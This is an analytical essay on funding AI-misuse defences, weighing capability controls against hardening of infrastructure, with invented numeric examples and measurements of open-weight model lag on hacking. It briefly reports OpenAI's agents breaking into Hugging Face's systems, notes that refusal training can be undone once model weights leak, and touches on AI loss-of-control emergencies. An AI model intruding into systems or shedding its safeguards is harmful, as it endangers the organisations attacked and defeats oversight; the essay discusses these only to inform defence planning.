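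*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sets out the argument for the worst catastrophes and divides protection into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everybody. This is a much narrower meaning of resilience than a society's general ability to withstand harm and recover from it. If terrorists tried to start a pandemic with an engineered virus, keeping dangerous information from them would be prevention, detecting the first cases early would be response, and isolated communities that the virus never reached would provide resilience.

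Capability controls belong to the prevention layer, but hardening can belong to more than one layer. For example, screening DNA orders may prevent an attack, while a stockpile of medicines helps with the response. The reasoning still applies to choosing between controls and hardening, because it holds for any protections that an attack has to get past one after another.

The chance of extinction is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that a risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. With invented values of 20%, 50% and 10%, p is 1%, and halving any one of the three reduces it to 0.5%. Cutting five percentage points instead reduces p to 0.75% if the cut is to c, 0.9% if it is to g, and 0.5% if it is to e.

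A funder should therefore ask which layer's chance of failure would be cheapest to halve. A layer that is almost certain to fail is usually a bad choice. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global whatever anyone does, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would fund asteroid deflection and secure food supplies rather than the response layer.

When every layer has a decent chance of working, defence in depth favours funding all of them, because returns diminish within each layer. Once a funder has paid for the cheap and effective measures in one layer, further money does more good in another. A small budget may run out before that point, so the advice to spread money applies only to fairly large budgets.

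### Splitting a budget between controls and hardening

Suppose a government has 100 units of money for two layers, controls and hardening, and an attack does harm only if it gets past both. A layer that receives x units has a c/(c + x) chance of failing, where c is the spending that cuts that chance to a half. Let c be 10 for controls and 40 for hardening, assuming that one control covers every target while each hospital and water company needs its own defences. All these numbers are invented.

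| Controls | Hardening | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 9.1% |
| 65 | 35 | 7.1% |
| 50 | 50 | 7.4% |
| 0 | 100 | 28.6% |

The best split is 65 for controls and 35 for hardening. The risk is 400 divided by (10 + x)(40 + y), where x and y are the amounts spent on controls and hardening. The two factors always add up to 150, so their product is largest, and the risk lowest, when each is 75.

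Counting halvings gives the same answer. The first 10 units spent on controls halve the chance that they fail, the next 20 halve it again, and a third halving would take 40 more. The first halving for hardening also takes 40. Once controls have 30 units, another unit does as much good in either layer, so the government should split the remaining 70 evenly between them. If it had only 30 units, it should spend them all on controls.

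An even split between defences and controls is almost as good as the best one, so the exact percentages are not worth arguing about. Controls alone also do fairly well. When one layer is cheap and reliable, there is a modest case for adding a second.

### Controls that lapse

The example assumes that controls work for as long as the danger lasts. They might work for only the first third of that period if anyone can then download an equally capable model without safeguards. After that, hardening would be the only protection. The best split would then be about 13% for controls and 87% for hardening, with a risk of 25.6%, compared with 37.9% if a government kept the 65 to 35 split.

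| Share of the period for which controls hold | Best split, controls to hardening | Risk with the best split | Risk with 65 to 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 65 to 35 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Nine tenths | 47 to 53 | 11.1% | 11.7% |
| Half | 20 to 80 | 22.2% | 30.2% |
| One third | 13 to 87 | 25.6% | 37.9% |
| One tenth | 2 to 98 | 28.5% | 48.7% |

Hardening gets more than half of the money even when controls hold for nine tenths of the period. So much of the remaining risk falls in the unprotected tenth that reducing it justifies slightly weaker controls.

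The left-hand column can also represent the share of attacks that controls affect. If half of all attackers did not use AI and controls never lapsed, the best split would again be 20 to 80.

The example assumes that controls hold for a fixed time. Some spending on controls, such as better protection against model theft, may make them hold for longer, which would favour controls.

### How long controls hold

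Most controls on an AI capability stop working once an open-weight model has the same capability. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models is therefore a rough measure of how long controls on a given capability last.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. On the networks it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. The open-weight model therefore lagged by four to seven months, compared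 with a lag of six to ten through most of 2025.

AISI puts less weight on the networks because it has fewer of them. The networks also lacked active defenders, so they don't show how a model would do against a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so these models may be slightly better than they looked.

Other measurements give a similar range. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to a closed model from February. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag at six to seven months in October, using different tests and a newer open-weight model. These estimates don't clearly show that the lag is still shrinking.

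In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held, but that openly available models had become much more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced in June. Defenders had about five months between the two. In spring 2026, AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It could not tell from its July results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps, but at least one has now come close.

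The lag may be shorter for general ability. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted 93 days for the best open-weight model on 3 December. But scores on public tests may overstate the ability of open-weight models, because developers can train them on the questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

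Most of these figures concern hacking or general ability. AISI warns against applying its results to other skills, so the lag for dangerous biological knowledge could be quite different.

The cost of running a model also limits who can misuse it, and that cost is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that needed $100,000 of computing would need about $7,700 a year later and $600 after two years. Estimates vary with the test and the method, and those collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, so the fall in cost is much more certain than its speed.

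Models that fit on one consumer graphics card match the best models of the time within a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings. People can then run that level of AI on their own computers, where monitoring at data centres also cannot detect misuse.

Closed models are getting cheaper as well. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives this as a reason to think open models are less of a threat than they appear. This is a fair point about competition for customers, but a criminal whose requests a closed model refuses doesn't choose on price.

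How much a lag of about six months matters depends on how far ahead a funder looks. It covers a third of an 18-month period but only a tenth of a five-year one, and a capability stays available once it has spread. For any one capability, a longer view therefore favours hardening. But new capabilities keep appearing in closed models, each with a new lag before it spreads, so controls stay useful after any one model has spread.

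### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner bases a strategy on this lag. She distinguishes frontier targets, which are whatever models are most advanced at the time, from fixed-capability targets, which are particular abilities such as helping a novice attack the electricity grid. Building the most advanced model costs more every year, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But controls against terrorists and criminals have to restrict fixed abilities, which quickly get cheaper to reproduce, so the controls must cover more people every year.

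She compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon took less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Her alternative is to treat the lag as an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, using the newest AI in defensive software before attackers have it, and planning for recovery. For biological attacks, her examples include DNA screening, stocks of protective equipment, vaccines that work against many viruses, and better disease monitoring. She offers these only as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

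Companies can lengthen a buffer by keeping a new capability private for longer, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, though only for a matter of weeks. They can also forecast a capability earlier so that defenders can start preparing sooner, for example by testing how much a model helps people with a biological task and publishing a warning. If defenders learn of a capability three months before it appears, and open-weight models take six months to match it, defenders have nine months to prepare.

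Defence in depth needs spending on both controls and defences. Controls delay threats, but the delay helps little unless somebody uses it to harden targets. Toner stresses that hardening them would take large, urgent projects. She also accepts that the delay may be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together.

### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose three ways for governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, much as governments have kept fissile material from them.

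1. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient of each chip, inspectors would check that it was still there, and chips could report their location and shut down if somebody moved them.
2. Information security means protecting models from theft. The standard would be high enough to stop terrorists and ideological insiders but not a rival superpower, which they think would take years and drive away foreign researchers.
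3. AI security means safeguards on the models that the public can use, with looser rules for customers who prove that they have a legitimate need.

They would also seek an international agreement not to publish the parameters of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, because nobody can take a model back once its parameters are published.

They mainly argue that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and that governments should limit it if it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic. They put AI's uses in biology and against critical infrastructure in the second group. An engineered virus can spread while scientists work on a cure, and many old viruses still have none. Power and water companies often run software that they can't patch for years, because the systems must never stop or the maker has gone out of business.

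Toner describes Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. But the April 2025 version of their paper states that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" but that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Their examples are sturdier infrastructure and stocks of protective equipment, both of which Toner also wants. When she presses other supporters of nonproliferation, she finds that they often want a delay of only a year or two.

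Both sides therefore agree that controls should create a delay and that hardening should use it. They differ over how long and how strict the controls should be. Toner supports limited delays and fears the surveillance that a lasting ban would need. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers will keep the advantage for a long time, so they would keep controls in place for as long as possible. In the example, they would expect controls to last for a larger share of the period and hardening to cost more, and both assumptions raise the share of funding for controls. The recent lags fit Toner's view better for hacking, but they can't settle the question for biology. Kapoor and Narayanan, who would make resilience the main defence, rely on controls even less than Toner does.

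Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She doesn't apply it to frontier targets, for which she thinks chip export controls are more realistic, or to AI systems that might escape human control. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of adapting to machines more capable than people. Another reason for caution, from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, is that an adversary trying to kill everyone, unlike an asteroid, can foresee survival plans and act against them. Hardening would achieve less against such an adversary, so prevention should get more of the money.

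Hardening could still help to keep AI systems under control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that the field has focused almost entirely on prevention and alignment and overlooked resilience. In an emergency, a government might have to shut down computer systems that supply food, water or power. If hospitals and water companies could operate without those systems for a while, the shutdown would do less harm and officials would be more willing to order it. Spending on one layer would then strengthen another, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

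### One event that defeats several layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define the chance that an attack gets through each layer of defence as its chance after passing the earlier layers. Using the chance for all attacks instead can understate the risk. Suppose one attack in ten gets past an AI company's safeguards, and a hospital's own defences stop half of all attacks. Multiplying the chances of getting through each layer gives a combined risk of 5%. But criminals who can evade the safeguards are probably more skilled than most, so the hospital may stop only a fifth of their attacks, which would make the risk 8%.

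A worse problem is what engineers call common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several layers at once. If the first example, in which controls never lapse, also included a 5% chance of an event that knocks out both controls and hardening, the risk with the 65 to 35 split would rise from 7.1% to 11.8%. That is the 5%, plus 7.1% of the remaining 95%.

The best split doesn't change, because the 5% chance of the shared failure is the same however the government divides its money. Doubling the whole budget to 200 units would lower the risk to 7.4%, but no amount of spending on the two layers could bring it below 5%. A third kind of spending, aimed at the shared failure, would help more. If 10 of the 100 units could halve the chance of that failure, the total risk would be 10.5%, even with only 90 units left for the two layers.

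The safeguards on a closed model are a likely place for a shared failure. Hendrycks and colleagues picture five of them as slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the others: text filters, training to refuse requests, "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model's processing of dangerous topics, customer checks, and monitoring. These may well work as separate layers against a customer who tries to trick the model. But if a thief publishes the model's parameters, the five amount to roughly one layer, because the filters, customer checks and monitoring all vanish together and people can often undo the training as well.

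Defenders can create the same problem by relying on the companies that run the controls. Britain's new laboratory for detecting biological threats will use models and computing credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI is subsidising tools for organisations that protect essential services. A serious breach at one company might give attackers its model and force it to suspend the service that defenders use. One government can also weaken both controls and defences, as the US administration did when it loosened the chip rules and stopped the BRIC grants in 2025.

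A disaster in one place can disable protections somewhere else. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on an airport runway. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain that a terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted flights to the airport, and that the congestion prevented it from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

The remedy is to have fallbacks that don't depend on AI systems or the companies that run them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends separate backups, alternative means of communication, replacement equipment and practised ways of working when AI systems are unavailable. Bengio and colleagues list designs that let people keep critical functions going when an AI system fails. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the simpler example of not storing the plan for a power cut only on a computer. Spare transformers and paper hospital records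 also meet this standard.

### Defences that take years

Some people would put controls first because hardening is slow. A large transformer takes more than two years to arrive, and towns have waited even longer for BRIC money. In the example, hardening works from the first day, which is unrealistic.

Suppose instead that controls hold for the first third of the period and hardening starts to work only when they lapse, so only one layer protects people at any time. The best split then gives about 29% of the money to controls and 71% to hardening, compared with 13% and 87% when hardening works at once, and the risk is 32.6%. So the objection is right that slow defences justify more money for controls.

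Controls should protect people first, but the government has to pay for slow defences, such as hardening, at the start. If it began hardening only when the controls lapsed, and the work again took a third of the period, people would have no protection for that third and the risk would be 53.9%.

Some hardening is quick. A hospital can require a second proof of identity at login in much less time than a utility needs to replace a transformer. With a buffer of five or six months, the quickest measures should come first, even if slower ones would eventually do more good.

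### Tools that help both sides

Hardening can also help attackers, because a published fix reveals the flaw it repairs. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the code some time before the new version reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn such fixes into working attacks during this delay, which used to be harmless.

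People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic, Papadatos, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

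Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered his view after a wave of serious flaws that some called "Black October". He saw more people and money going into repairs, and took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. He also expected reported flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off.

A rough test for sharing a tool is whether the fall in attacks' success rate outweighs the rise in their number. If sharing it leads to 20% more serious attacks, the share that succeed has to fall by more than a sixth for the number of successful attacks to drop. A company that patches within days may easily see that drop, but a water company that never installs updates would be worse off.

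This objection favours not less hardening overall but hardening that reveals nothing to attackers, such as offline backups, separate network segments, spare equipment and faster installation of updates. It also supports giving defenders the strongest tools before everyone else, which is a form of control. The Next Web article notes a gap in a new voluntary White House scheme, which reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

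### Biology

Biological defence may stay harder than attack for a long time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the hope of a complete defence with the 1980s American programme to shoot down nuclear missiles, which failed despite heavy spending. If they are right, each halving of the chance that hardening fails will cost more than the last.

In the example, suppose the first halving for biological hardening costs 90 units instead of 40. If controls hold throughout, the best split between controls and defence moves from 65:35 to 90:10. If controls hold for only a third of the period, it moves from 13:87 to just 17:83, because a weak defence is better than none once the controls have gone. The difficulty of biological defence is therefore a strong reason to favour controls only for people who expect the controls to last.

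Controls on AI capabilities might last longer in biology than in hacking. An attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as advice from a model, and DNA screening can block some of the materials. An agreement not to publish models with expert skills in virology would affect few other uses. But controls on open-weight models are weak now. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison.

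Masks and clean indoor air work even against unknown viruses, so hardening against a pandemic can also begin before there is a cure. Early detection is especially valuable because an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every three days, responding a week sooner means facing about a fifth as many cases. On present evidence, a sensible budget would give controls a larger share for biological threats than for cyberattacks, and would spend most of the money for biological hardening on measures that work against any pathogen.

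### A gap that may be justified

If controls do more good per dollar, they should get more money. In the original example, hardening gets 35 units out of 100. So finding that hardening gets less than controls would not prove that anyone made a mistake.

A cost advantage justifies a smaller gap than people might expect, though. If the first halving for controls costs 1 unit instead of 10 and controls hold throughout, the best split moves only from 65/35 to about 70/30, because the cheap layer quickly becomes very reliable and further money does more good elsewhere. If controls hold for a third of the period, the same lower cost reduces their best share from 13 to about 7, because a few units make them nearly as good as they can be.

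The choice also depends on whether the comparison includes private costs as well as public spending. Chip controls and DNA screening rules look cheap in a public budget because companies bear most of the cost. Counting every cost would probably make grants for hospitals and towns look better.

The right mix for defence in depth depends on what the next million dollars would achieve in each layer, and there is little evidence about this. Researchers have estimated the return on flood defences and some other kinds of hardening, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many attacks controls such as chip rules or safeguards prevent per dollar.
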